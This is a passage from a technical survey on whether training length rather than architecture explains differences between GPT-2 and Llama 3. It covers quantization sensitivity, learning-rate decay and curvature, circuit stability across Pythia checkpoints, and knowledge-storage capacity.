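The table sorts the evidence by what a researcher might measure. It applies to models that are trained with Adam or AdamW and that normalise before each block, as GPT-2 and Llama 3 do.

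| Aspect | Effect of longer training | Could length explain a difference between GPT-2 and Llama 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of massive activations | None after the first 2 billion tokens or so | No |
| Which dimensions contain them | None after about 8 billion tokens in Pythia 410M; the random seed decides | No |
| Ratio of largest to median value | Slow rise in middle layers, early peak and decline elsewhere | Partly, depending on the layer |
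| Size of the largest value | Rises, then levels off or falls | Yes, but so could weight decay or the learning rate |
| Isolation of the top few | Grows throughout Pythia's run | Yes, if GPT-2's training was short |
| Strength of attention sinks | Grows between 100 and 200 billion tokens at 7B | Yes, but so could the type of MLP |
| Damage from setting massive activations to zero | Unknown | Open |

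The last row concerns the sharpest difference between GPT-2 and Llama, and investigating it would take few resources. Researchers could repeat the zeroing experiment of Owen and colleagues on the checkpoints of Stanford's GPT-2 replicas and of Pythia. If the damage grew with further training, length would become a serious alternative explanation to architecture. If zeroing did little damage to models with GPT-2's architecture at every checkpoint, including those well past 100 billion tokens, length would be an unlikely cause.

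## Sensitivity to quantization

Post-training quantization stores a trained model's numbers with fewer bits, which shifts each number slightly and usually raises the loss. Two papers from 2024 concluded that this rise grows with training length. If so, Llama 3 should tolerate quantization less well than GPT-2 even if the two had the same architecture. Later experiments traced much of the growth to learning-rate decay, although very long training probably adds to it.

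### Rounding weights and activations

The simplest way to store weights with $b$ bits is to choose a step size $s$ and replace each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of it:

$$\hat w = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Quantizing the weights 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 to 4 bits gives a step of $0.70/7 = 0.10$. The computer stores the integers 7, 3, −1 and 0, and the model calculates with 0.70, 0.30, −0.10 and 0. No weight changes by more than half a step. With 8 bits, the step is 0.0055, and the weights hardly change.

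A single large weight can make the step too coarse for the others. If the first weight were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all become zero. Software therefore usually rounds weights in groups of about 128, each with its own step. More elaborate methods also compensate for some of the rounding error. GPTQ, the method used in most of the studies below, rounds a layer's weights in turn and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error in the layer's output on some sample text.

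Activations are harder to round than weights, mainly because of their outliers. If the whole residual stream of Llama 2 7B shared one 8-bit step size, the largest activation, 2,622, would require a step of about 21, and a typical value of 0.2 would round to zero. Giving each token its own step size limits the rounding error from a massive activation to one token, but outlier dimensions still cause rounding error at many tokens.

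Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that activations were more sensitive than weights to rounding during training. Runs with 3-bit weights were stable, but runs with 3-bit activations often diverged. Activations were rounded in coarser steps than weights in these runs, but they were still more sensitive when the steps were equally fine.

Most of the evidence on training length comes from quantizing only the weights. Activation outliers matter less in that case, though a large activation still magnifies the rounding error of every weight it multiplies.

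### The claim of 2024

Kumar and colleagues trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and then rounded the weights with GPTQ. The quantization error $\delta$ grew with the number of training tokens $T$, shrank with the number of parameters $N$, and rose steeply as they removed bits:

$$\delta(N,T,b) = C\,\frac{T^{\gamma_T}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-b/\gamma_b}$$

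The fitted exponents were $\gamma_T \approx 0.51$ and $\gamma_N \approx 0.34$, with $\gamma_b \approx 0.59$. Training on ten times as many tokens therefore multiplies the error by 3.2, and removing one bit multiplies it by about 5.4. The formula explained 97% of the variation, and the trend also appeared with plain rounding and with AWQ, another common method.

Kumar and colleagues treat the error as roughly a function of tokens per parameter because the two exponents are similar. But if a developer doubles both the parameters and the tokens, the formula predicts 12% more error, even though the ratio stays the same.

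An odd consequence is that more training can make the quantized model worse. In the Chinchilla formula, more data lowers the loss through the term $B/T^{\beta}$, while $\delta$ rises. The two effects cancel at

$$T_{\text{crit}} = \left(\frac{\beta B\,N^{\gamma_N}\,e^{b/\gamma_b}}{\gamma_T\,C}\right)^{\frac{1}{\gamma_T+\beta}}.$$

Beyond this point, further training raises the quantized model's loss even as it lowers the original's. Each extra bit multiplies $T_{\text{crit}}$ by about 5, so at 8 bits it is too large to matter. Kumar and colleagues expect the problem to become noticeable at around 5 bits in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

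Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached the same conclusion from existing models. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and rounded the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. The last checkpoints had seen about 206 billion tokens. Their fitted law is

$$\delta = \frac{0.017\;T^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\;b^{5.50}},$$

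where $N$ again leaves out embeddings. The exponent for tokens is nearly the same as in the other formula. The one for model size is smaller, so doubling both parameters and tokens raises the error by 23%. The law's main message is that successful 4-bit quantization may be a sign of short training. Ouyang and colleagues predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model would lose 0.2 in loss at 4 bits after about 4.5 trillion tokens, and a 405-billion-parameter model only after 48 trillion.

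### GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B under this law

Excluding embeddings, GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters and Llama 3 8B has about 7 billion. The table applies Ouyang and colleagues' law to both models, with three of the possible training lengths for GPT-2.

| Model and assumed training tokens | Predicted rise in loss, 4 bits | Predicted rise in loss, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 10 billion | 0.02 | 0.12 |
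| GPT-2 small, 100 billion | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small, 419 billion | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, 15 trillion | 0.41 | 2.0 |

Llama 3 8B is an estimated 2.4 to 17 times more sensitive to quantization than GPT-2 small, depending on how long OpenAI trained GPT-2. The exponents from Kumar and colleagues give a lower estimate of 1.3 to 9 times.

These numbers are extrapolations. Llama 3 8B was trained on 73 times as many tokens as any checkpoint used to fit the law, and neither it nor GPT-2 is a Pythia model. The law also treats repeated tokens as new, which may be wrong for GPT-2.

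Measurements suggest that the prediction for Llama 3 8B is too pessimistic. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy on standard tests survives quantization. With GPTQ, Llama 3 8B kept 94% at 4 bits and 68% at 3 bits. A rise of 2.0 in loss means a sevenfold rise in perplexity, and a model that damaged would be very unlikely to keep two thirds of its above-chance accuracy.

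The same measurements give mixed support to the idea that longer training causes fragility. The next table shows the accuracy kept at 3 bits.

| Model | Training tokens | Plain rounding | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 60% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 39% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Up to 18 trillion | 40% | 82% |

With plain rounding, the two models with long training do much worse than Llama 2. With GPTQ, Qwen2.5 does as well as Llama 2 despite training on up to nine times as many tokens. So the effect of training length, if the table shows one, depends on the rounding method. These are finished models trained with different recipes, so other differences between them could also explain the results.

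### The reply: learning-rate decay

In Ouyang and colleagues' data, the learning rate always fell as the number of training tokens rose, reaching about 30% of its peak at the last checkpoint they used. Their law could therefore describe the effect of the learning rate just as well as the effect of tokens.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues separated the two by looking at models that developers trained with a constant learning rate followed by a short decay. The clearest case is SmolLM3, which spent roughly the first 10 of its 11 trillion tokens at a constant rate. With GPTQ, its quantization error rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed nearly flat for trillions of tokens. When the learning rate started to fall, the error jumped by far more than it had at any earlier stage. (They report error relative to the model's loss, which makes the same absolute rise count for more in a better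 model.)

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens showed the same pattern. In the OLMo 2 models, the error rose gradually during the slow cosine decay of the learning rate and sharply during the short linear decay at the end. The error was less regular in Amber 7B and Apertus 8B, with an unexplained jump in one and large fluctuations in the other, but in both it increased as the learning rate fell.

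Developers often change the data when they start decaying the learning rate, so observing their models can't rule out other causes. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own models with the architecture of Pythia 160M. They trained one model at a constant learning rate up to 100 billion tokens, and made finished models by branching off at several points from 12 billion tokens onwards and decaying the rate. Quantization error rose slightly during the constant phase and spiked in every decay. It was about the same in all the finished models, although the longest run used more than eight times as many tokens as the shortest.

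They also tried to reproduce Kumar and colleagues' result with 70- and 160-million-parameter models. With cosine schedules, longer runs again had larger errors. With a constant learning rate and a short decay, the error grew more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter one.

Kumar and colleagues partly anticipated the objection by repeating their test on a 30-million-parameter model with a linear learning rate decay instead of a cosine. The error still grew with the number of training tokens. But a linear decay also stretches over the whole run, so a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates. They didn't test the kind of schedule that later made the difference.

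In experiments by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, a higher peak learning rate also led to a smaller quantization error. Models trained at peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar losses before quantization, but the model trained at 0.003 had the lower loss afterwards. The researchers saw the same pattern in OLMo 2 7B after 300 billion tokens. Stronger weight decay also reduced the error, but by less.

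The learning rate at the end of training does not fully determine quantization error, however. In one comparison, a cosine run with a high peak rate ended with a smaller 4-bit error than runs with a constant rate followed by a short decay.

Training length could still matter, because its effect might be small at moderate ratios of tokens to parameters and appear at high ones. The 160-million-parameter model was trained on at most 625 tokens per parameter, about a third of Llama 3 8B's 1,900. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has more than twice as many tokens per parameter at the same token budget, the error continued to grow with more tokens.

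### Curvature

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues explain the jump by the shape of the loss around the final weights. Near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, changing the weights $w$ by a small amount $\Delta$ changes the loss by about

$$L(w+\Delta) - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes its curvature. The same rounding does little damage in a flat valley and a lot in a sharp one.

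If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over half a step in each direction, each has a variance of $s^2/12$. With one step size for all weights, the expected damage is then

$$\frac{s^2}{24}\,\text{tr}(H),$$

where the trace $\text{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Going from 4 to 3 bits widens the step from a seventh to a third of the largest weight, so the damage should grow by a factor of $(7/3)^2 \approx 5.4$. The law of Kumar and colleagues has the same factor, and that of Ouyang and colleagues has 4.9. GPTQ doesn't produce independent errors, so the close match is partly luck, but the approximation is at least in the right range.

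A high learning rate keeps training out of sharp valleys. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, with curvature $h$. A step of plain gradient descent gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta h w = (1-\eta h)\,w,$$

which overshoots further each time if $h > 2/\eta$. The optimizer can therefore settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$, and lowering $\eta$ opens up sharper regions. AdamW rescales its gradients, so this limit applies to it only loosely.

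The measurements fit this account. In the 160-million-parameter runs, the trace stayed level while the learning rate was constant, then rose abruptly along with the quantization error as the rate decayed. Higher peak learning rates left the model in flatter regions, and rounding then raised the loss less even though it moved the weights further.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tested a competing explanation for the quantization error, that it comes from the growth of the gradient towards the end of training. A modified optimizer removed most of that growth, but the error stayed almost the same.

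All this is still a correlation, because curvature and quantization error both follow the learning rate. A better test is to change the curvature deliberately. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, did this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

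Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens (200 to 3,200 tokens per parameter). At the highest token counts, 4-bit rounding raised the loss of models trained with SAM a third to a half as much as it raised the loss of models trained with AdamW. They also used SAM for just the last 50 billion tokens of training in a copy of OLMo 2 1B. Under 4-bit quantization, that model lost 40% less accuracy than one that finished training with the standard recipe.

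Their results also support the original claim about length. Rounding did much more damage to AdamW models after 192 billion tokens than after 12 billion, even when the learning rate stayed constant until the last 10% of steps and then decayed. That type of schedule had removed the trend in the 160-million-parameter model. The most likely reason for the difference is the ratio, which goes five times higher here. But the longer run also had 16 times as many decay steps, and Watts and colleagues found that shorter decays reduce the damage. Lengthening only the constant phase would settle this.

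### A sudden rise in Pythia 160M

*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) directly challenges learning-rate decay as the explanation. Armstrong measured the 4-bit error of all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 160M, using plain rounding in groups of 128 weights because methods like GPTQ would repair part of the damage. The 4-bit gap in the table is the percentage by which rounding raises perplexity, and the last column converts it into a rise in loss.

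| Step | Learning rate, share of peak | Perplexity before rounding | 4-bit gap | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91% | 35.7 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 70,000 | 57% | 33.7 | 11% | 0.11 |
| 77,000 | 50% | 33.4 | 13% | 0.12 |
| 83,000 | 44% | 34.4 | 19% | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 47% | 0.39 |
| 120,000 | 16% | 34.9 | 158% | 0.95 |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 517% | 1.82 |

The gap grew slowly for more than half of training, then rapidly from around step 77,000, when the perplexity before rounding reached its lowest value and stopped improving. Armstrong points out that the start of the learning rate decay can't be the trigger, because the rate had been falling since step 1,430. Armstrong thinks the updates after about step 77,000 no longer helped the model but kept moving its weights to values that the coarse 4-bit grid represents badly.

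Armstrong ran several controls:

- With 8 bits, the gap stayed below 1% throughout. The damage therefore depends on the coarseness of the grid.
- Outlying weights, which would force a larger step, don't explain the rise. Armstrong measured them by excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. It peaked near step 87,000 and then fell from 28 to 3 while the gap exploded.
- Nine new runs continued from step 70,000 for 30,000 steps, three each with the original schedule, with repeated jumps back to the peak rate, and with short bursts at five times the peak rate. The average gaps at the end were 12.3%, 16.7% and 11.5%. The bursts came at a high price, with a perplexity of 76 before rounding compared with 44 for the original schedule.

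The new runs raise a problem that Armstrong mentions only in passing. With the original schedule, their gap at step 100,000 was 12%, compared with 47% in the real Pythia run. The new runs used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million, so they trained on about 250 million new tokens instead of 63 billion. At face value, this suggests that the number of tokens, rather than the learning rate, is the cause. But the new runs are poor copies of the original, because small batches also make the updates much noisier and the runs' perplexity rose from 34 to 44.

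Armstrong's timing argument doesn't exclude the learning rate either. From step 77,000 to the end, the learning rate fell fivefold while the rise in loss grew fifteenfold. The learning rate could be responsible if its effect is much stronger at low values, as the steep increase at the end of other runs suggests.

SmolLM3 is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's account. Its loss was also nearly flat for trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, but its quantization error stayed flat until the learning rate decayed, then jumped while the loss was improving again. If a plateau in the loss were enough to make a model fragile, SmolLM3 should have become fragile much earlier. However, the two studies differ in model size and rounding method, and Armstrong's result comes from a single training run of one small model. PolyPythias offers nine more seeds of the same model, so the measurement could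 be repeated without training new models.

The smooth law of Ouyang and colleagues doesn't fit this run well. For a model of this size after 300 billion tokens, it predicts that loss will rise by 0.14 at 4 bits, but Armstrong measured a rise of 1.82. GPTQ may account for much of the difference, but a power law in tokens can't produce a long plateau followed by a sharp rise.

### Averaging instead of decaying

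If decay causes much of the damage, developers might avoid that damage by averaging recent checkpoints instead of using a decay. Averaging cancels some of the random movement of the weights, which decay also reduces. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tried this on a 160-million-parameter model, averaging five checkpoints at a time. The averaged models were worse than those with a decay before rounding, but as good or better after rounding to 3 bits. The released OLMo 2 7B, an average of three models, likewise had a smaller error than any of the three.

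Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain when averaging works. They describe a checkpoint as the point that training would have reached on average, plus noise from the particular order of the data. If checkpoint $d$ (counted backwards from the latest one, which is 0) has weight $w_d$ in the average, then

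$$\text{lag} = \sum_d d\,w_d, \qquad \text{noise} = \sum_d w_d^2.$$

Lag is how far the average trails the latest checkpoint, and noise is the share of the random variance that remains after averaging. An equal average of ten checkpoints has a lag of 4.5 checkpoints and a noise of 10%. If the weights instead decrease linearly with checkpoint age, the lag is 3 checkpoints and the noise is 13%.

The best compromise between noise and lag depends on the number of bits. In models with the architecture of OPT 125M, averages with less noise did better at 2 bits, and those with less lag did better at 4 bits. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues' method gave a lower average perplexity across 4, 3 and 2 bits than two decay schedules did, with the largest advantage at 2 bits.

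Checkpoint averaging complicates any comparison of released models. Two models with the same architecture and number of training tokens can differ in quantization error because one developer averaged checkpoints and the other didn't.

### Other changes to the weights

Long training may make models fragile to other changes in their weights besides rounding. Jacob Springer and co-workers reported in 2025 that models can be pretrained for too long, a problem they called catastrophic overtraining. As Watts and colleagues summarise the finding, more pretraining beyond some point still lowers the base model's loss but makes the model worse after fine-tuning.

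Watts and colleagues found the same in their own models. They fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on code, mathematics, instructions and music, and measured how much the loss on ordinary web text rose. In AdamW models, it rose more the longer they had been pretrained. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on web text by about 0.5 in an AdamW model and by 0.1 in a SAM model that had learned the code equally well.

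They also added random Gaussian noise to the weights, which involves neither a rounding grid nor new training data. The noise did the most harm at the highest token counts, around 3,200 tokens per parameter, and SAM again reduced the damage. The similar results for rounding, fine-tuning and noise suggest a general sensitivity to changes in the weights, as the curvature explanation implies. A mismatch with the 4-bit grid is unlikely to explain all three.

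The optimizer changes how this fragility develops. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with Muon in models with 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon always reached a lower loss in pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Muon models were better only up to a certain pretraining length, beyond which AdamW models were better. The switch came at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at only 10 in the largest. A GPT-2 replica trained with Muon could therefore differ from one trained with AdamW in ways that appear only after long training.

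### What this says about interpretability

Sensitivity to quantization is weak evidence of which features a model has. Two models can compute exactly the same function and still differ greatly in quantization error. Before each MLP block, Llama 3 multiplies every entry of the normalised vector by a learned number in $\gamma$. Multiplying one of these numbers by 100 and dividing all the MLP weights applied to that entry by 100 leaves the model's outputs, neurons and residual stream unchanged. But those weights are now tiny compared with the others in their rounding groups, so plain 4-bit rounding sets most of them to zero, which removes most of that entry's effect on the MLP.

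A larger quantization error in Llama 3 than in GPT-2 is therefore not evidence of more superposition or different circuits. Kumar and colleagues do suggest a possible link, which is that networks may build late features out of earlier ones, so damage to an early feature also harms everything built on it. Sensitivity would then increase with the number of such dependencies. They call the idea speculative, and none of these studies tested it on a language model's features.

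Quantization can affect interpretability research more directly when researchers study quantized models. GPT-2 small takes up about 0.25 GB with 16-bit weights, so it doesn't need to be compressed. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 GB, and a researcher whose graphics card has too little memory may use a 4-bit version of about 4 GB. A GPT-2 finding could then fail on Llama 3 partly because quantization degraded the copy the researcher studied.

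Zhou and colleagues measured this damage inside the network by comparing the activations of original and quantized models. Error introduced at one layer can shrink, persist or grow in later layers, and it grows less in larger models. An SAE trained on the original activations would therefore receive somewhat different inputs in the quantized model. At 3 bits, the damage also varied by task. Llama 3 8B quantized with GPTQ kept 85% of its above-chance accuracy on common-sense questions but only 58% on questions that require knowledge, so studies of fact recall are at particular risk. Repeating a few measurements on the 16-bit model would show whether rounding affected the result.

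## Findings tested across training length

Longer training can change a model's outliers or features without affecting a particular finding, because the finding may not depend on them. That was the fourth premise of the confound argument. The most direct test is to check for the finding at different training lengths. Researchers have done this for a well-known GPT-2 circuit, for word predictions and for the storage of facts.

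### The circuit for choosing a name

A circuit consists of nodes, the few attention heads and MLP layers that suffice for one task, and edges, the connections that carry one node's output to another. The best-known circuit performs indirect-object identification. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and co-workers mapped the circuit in GPT-2 small, where it has three main steps:

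1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this on, which turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for such circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured performance on the name task as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". To test a candidate circuit, they replaced the activations on every edge outside it with activations from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still scores "Mary" higher, the circuit is enough to do the task. They estimated each edge's importance from gradients and searched for the smallest circuit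 that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

They did the same for three other tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a war's end date with a year later than its start, and making a verb agree with its subject.

### Same algorithm, different heads

Every model except the smallest learned the name task about equally well. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens, whatever the model's size. That is 12 to 50 tokens per parameter in Pythia 160M but only 0.7 to 3 in Pythia 2.8B, so tokens per parameter is the wrong measure of training length for this circuit. Total tokens and optimizer steps both fit much better, but they can't be separated in Pythia because all its sizes use the same batch size. GPT-2 would have reached this point within one pass over WebText, as with the heads that attend to the previous token, so training length can't explain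 why name movers would exist in only one of GPT-2 and Llama 3.

The attention heads that perform a task can change later in training. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes "12" after "11" or "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 developed it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed level through these changes.

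Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They worked out the final circuit of Pythia 160M and computed a score for each of its three steps at earlier checkpoints:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{h \in H} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}$$

Here $e_h$ is head $h$'s effect on the model's preference for "Mary" through the next step, and $H$ is the set of heads that behave as the algorithm requires. For example, a head could count as a name mover only if, in more than 10% of test cases, attending to a name would put that name among the five tokens the head promotes most.

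Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed steady in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were above 70% for the circuit's last step and generally above 50% for the others. The researchers identified the heads anew at each checkpoint, so a steady score means that the same types of heads kept accounting for most of the effect, even when the individual heads changed. Some change in the circuit is still possible, because heads of no known type could account for up to half of the effect in a step.

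A claim about the algorithm in GPT-2 small is more likely to hold at another training length than a claim about a particular head. How stable the heads are depends on the model and the task. Circuits in larger models kept more of the same nodes from checkpoint to checkpoint, but the circuit for "he" and "she" changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also had circuits with more nodes, and circuit size correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9.

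These results show the effect of training length for only one architecture, because every Pythia model has the same basic design. Pythia's training also ends at 300 billion tokens, 2% of Llama 3's total. In OLMo 1B, Bayazit and colleagues saw new features for subject-verb agreement, one of the tasks also tested in Pythia, emerge up to 3 trillion tokens. Stability up to 300 billion tokens therefore doesn't guarantee stability over trillions, at least for features.

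One part of the GPT-2 circuit did not carry over to Pythia. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already occurred. In GPT-2 small they hurt performance on the name task by suppressing "Mary". In Pythia they help, because the model already predicts both names strongly and the heads mostly suppress the repeated "John". Tigges and colleagues attribute the difference to this mechanism rather than to architecture. The two models differ in position vectors, block layout and training data, and perhaps in training length. Measuring whether these heads help or hurt at successive checkpoints of Stanford's GPT-2 replicas would show whether training length matters.

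### Word predictions

The replicas are well suited to such tests. Each run had 400,000 steps of about half a million tokens, for a total of roughly 210 billion tokens, or 23 passes over OpenWebText. That covers about half of the possible range of training lengths for GPT-2 small. Michaelov and colleagues used the replicas, along with Pythia and their own small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models, to study how word predictions change during training.

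For 1,418 checkpoints, they compared the probability a model gives to a word in a sentence with simpler estimates. One type of estimate is the $n$-gram probability, which depends only on how often the word follows the previous $n-1$ words in the training text. With $c_k$ for the previous $k$ words, it is

$$\hat p(w \mid c_{n-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{count}(c_{n-1}w)}{\text{count}(c_{n-1})} & \text{if the sequence occurs in the text} \\[2ex] 0.4\;\hat p(w \mid c_{n-2}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

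For $n = 1$ it is the word's overall frequency. They also measured how similar the word's meaning is to that of the preceding words, using a separate set of word vectors, and fitted

$$\log p_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_1 \log \hat p_1 + \beta_5 \log \hat p_5 + \beta_s\,\text{similarity} + \text{constant}.$$

In every model, the shift from word frequency to longer sequences had three phases. First $\beta_1$ rose sharply, then it fell while $\beta_5$ rose, and finally both changed only slowly. At the peak of $\beta_1$, the formula explained 86 to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. At the end of training, it still explained at least half, even in the largest models.

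The Mamba and RWKV runs had reached the third phase when they stopped at about 2 billion tokens. GPT-2 and Llama 3 must both be far beyond that point, so these phases can't explain why a finding holds in one and fails in the other. Some models still change somewhat during the third phase, though. The formula's fit levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters but declined furthest in the largest Pythia models, whose predictions came to reflect more than these simple statistics. Further training may therefore change a model of Llama's size more than one of GPT-2's.

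A GPT-2 checkpoint and a Pythia checkpoint trained on the same number of tokens can be at different stages of learning. The models trained on OpenWebText, including the GPT-2 replicas, generally entered the phases after fewer steps than Pythia, and each of their steps had only a quarter as many tokens, so they had trained on less than a quarter as many tokens by then. The two groups differ in data, batch size and learning rate, and any of these could be the reason.

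### Storing facts after 100 and 1,000 exposures

The clearest experiment to test all four combinations of architecture and training length is about factual knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people and calculated how much each model had learned.

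Artificial facts have an exact information content. There are about $S_0 = 2.1 \times 10^{14}$ possible combinations of attributes, so one person's attributes contain $\log_2 S_0 \approx 47.6$ bits. Names come from a list of $N_0 = 160$ million. For a model with $P$ parameters trained on $N$ people, the capacity ratio is

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 (N_0 S_0) - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right),$$

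where $p_1$ is the model's loss on a person's name and $p_2$ its total loss on the attributes. A model that has learned everything has $p_1 = \ln N$ and $p_2 = 0$. With a million people, that comes to $7.3 + 47.6 = 54.9$ bits per person, or 55 million bits altogether. A model with 27 million parameters that knew all of it would store about 2 bits per parameter.

Training length here means exposures, the number of times a fact occurs during training in any wording. The next table gives approximate peak capacity in bits per parameter. Its GPT-2 models use rotary position embeddings and no dropout, which makes them more similar to Llama than the original GPT-2 is.

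| Architecture | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama | 0.8 | 2 |
| GPT-2 without MLP layers | Below 0.7 | 2 |

After 1,000 exposures, architecture makes almost no difference. After 100, Llama's capacity can be 1.3 times lower than GPT-2's. This is an interaction of about

$$(2 - 0.8) - (2 - 1) = 0.2 \text{ bits per parameter}.$$

Compared with GPT-2's architecture, Llama's makes no difference to how much a model stores after 1,000 exposures and slightly reduces it after 100. But if GPT-2 were tested only after 100 exposures and Llama only after 1,000, Llama would appear to store twice as much, and someone might wrongly attribute the difference to its architecture.

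To find the cause of the handicap, Allen-Zhu and Li changed Llama into GPT-2 one part at a time. Replacing the gated MLP with an ordinary one closed the gap in all but the smallest models, which also needed GPT-2's tokenizer. Changing the activation function from SiLU to GELU and adding biases to the normalisation had no noticeable effect. Each gated model used the best of three learning rates, while the ungated models were tried with only one, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that gated MLPs learn more slowly and less stably. Some small Llama models also failed to train in a 16-bit number format that worked for GPT-2.

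These are finished runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, so they avoid the main problem with checkpoints. But other settings varied with length. In the runs with 10 million people, weight decay was ten times weaker for 1,000 exposures than for 100. Batch size also varied. With 100,000 people, the long runs took about 175,000 steps, and the short runs, whose batches were an eighth as large, must have taken about 140,000. Capacity still doubled from the short runs to the long ones, so the number of weight updates can't be the main reason for the increase.

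### What exposures mean for GPT-2 and Llama 3

The number of exposures varies from fact to fact, so no single number describes GPT-2 or Llama 3. Suppose a fact occurs ten times in every 10 billion tokens of text. GPT-2 would have had 10 exposures to it after one pass over WebText and 420 after 42 passes, while Llama 3 would have had 15,000. GPT-2 would be in the range where capacity still depends on training length and architecture, and Llama 3 would be well past it. For a fact a hundred times rarer, Llama 3 would have had only 150 exposures, and its gated MLPs could be a disadvantage.

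In one version of the experiment, each person's biography appeared 1,000 times in training with the same wording. In another, the wording changed almost every time. The models stored nearly the same number of bits in both cases. But in earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li had fine-tuned models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero for models trained on fixed wording, even though they could reproduce the biographies.

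GPT-2 was probably trained on WebText for many passes, so it may be able to recall some rare facts only in the wording used there. Llama 3 is more likely to have been trained on several wordings of the same facts. A finding about how GPT-2 recalls facts could then fail on Llama 3 because of the variety of the text, even if both models had the same number of exposures to each fact.

Data quality had a far larger effect than the gated MLP. When seven eighths of the training text described other people, too many for the model to learn, its capacity for the useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Training for 1,000 exposures reduced the loss to a factor of 1.3 relative to 100 exposures without the other texts. Adding a special token to the start of each useful text cut the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. OpenAI selected pages for WebText by their popularity on Reddit,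 whereas Llama 3's text comes from a much broader mixture, so a difference in data could easily hide an effect of architecture on knowledge or be mistaken for one.

The largest of these models had about 500 million parameters, and real facts are less uniform than invented biographies. The figure of 2 bits per parameter isn't settled either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside a later estimate of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. A different constant would have little effect on the comparison between architectures, since the same formula applies to all of them.

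### Facts in MLP layers or attention layers

One GPT-2 finding is that fact recall depends on early MLP layers. Choe and colleagues confirmed this in GPT-2 XL but not in Qwen 2.5. They point to architecture in their abstract but call the causes unclear in their discussion. Attention layers can hold facts even without MLP layers, since the models that lacked them stored as much as complete models after 1,000 exposures.

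Their results for other models make an architectural explanation less certain. They tested 17 models, including every size of GPT-2. Early attention layers contributed significantly in GPT-2 Large but showed no clear activity in GPT-2 Small or Medium. These models have the same design and training data and differ mainly in depth and width, so attention can become important without a change from GPT-2's architecture to Qwen's.

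Which model looks unusual also depends on the test. In one experiment, Choe and colleagues added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the model's original activations, and then corrupted them again in the layers where the effect of restoring them was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention corrupted | MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
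| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
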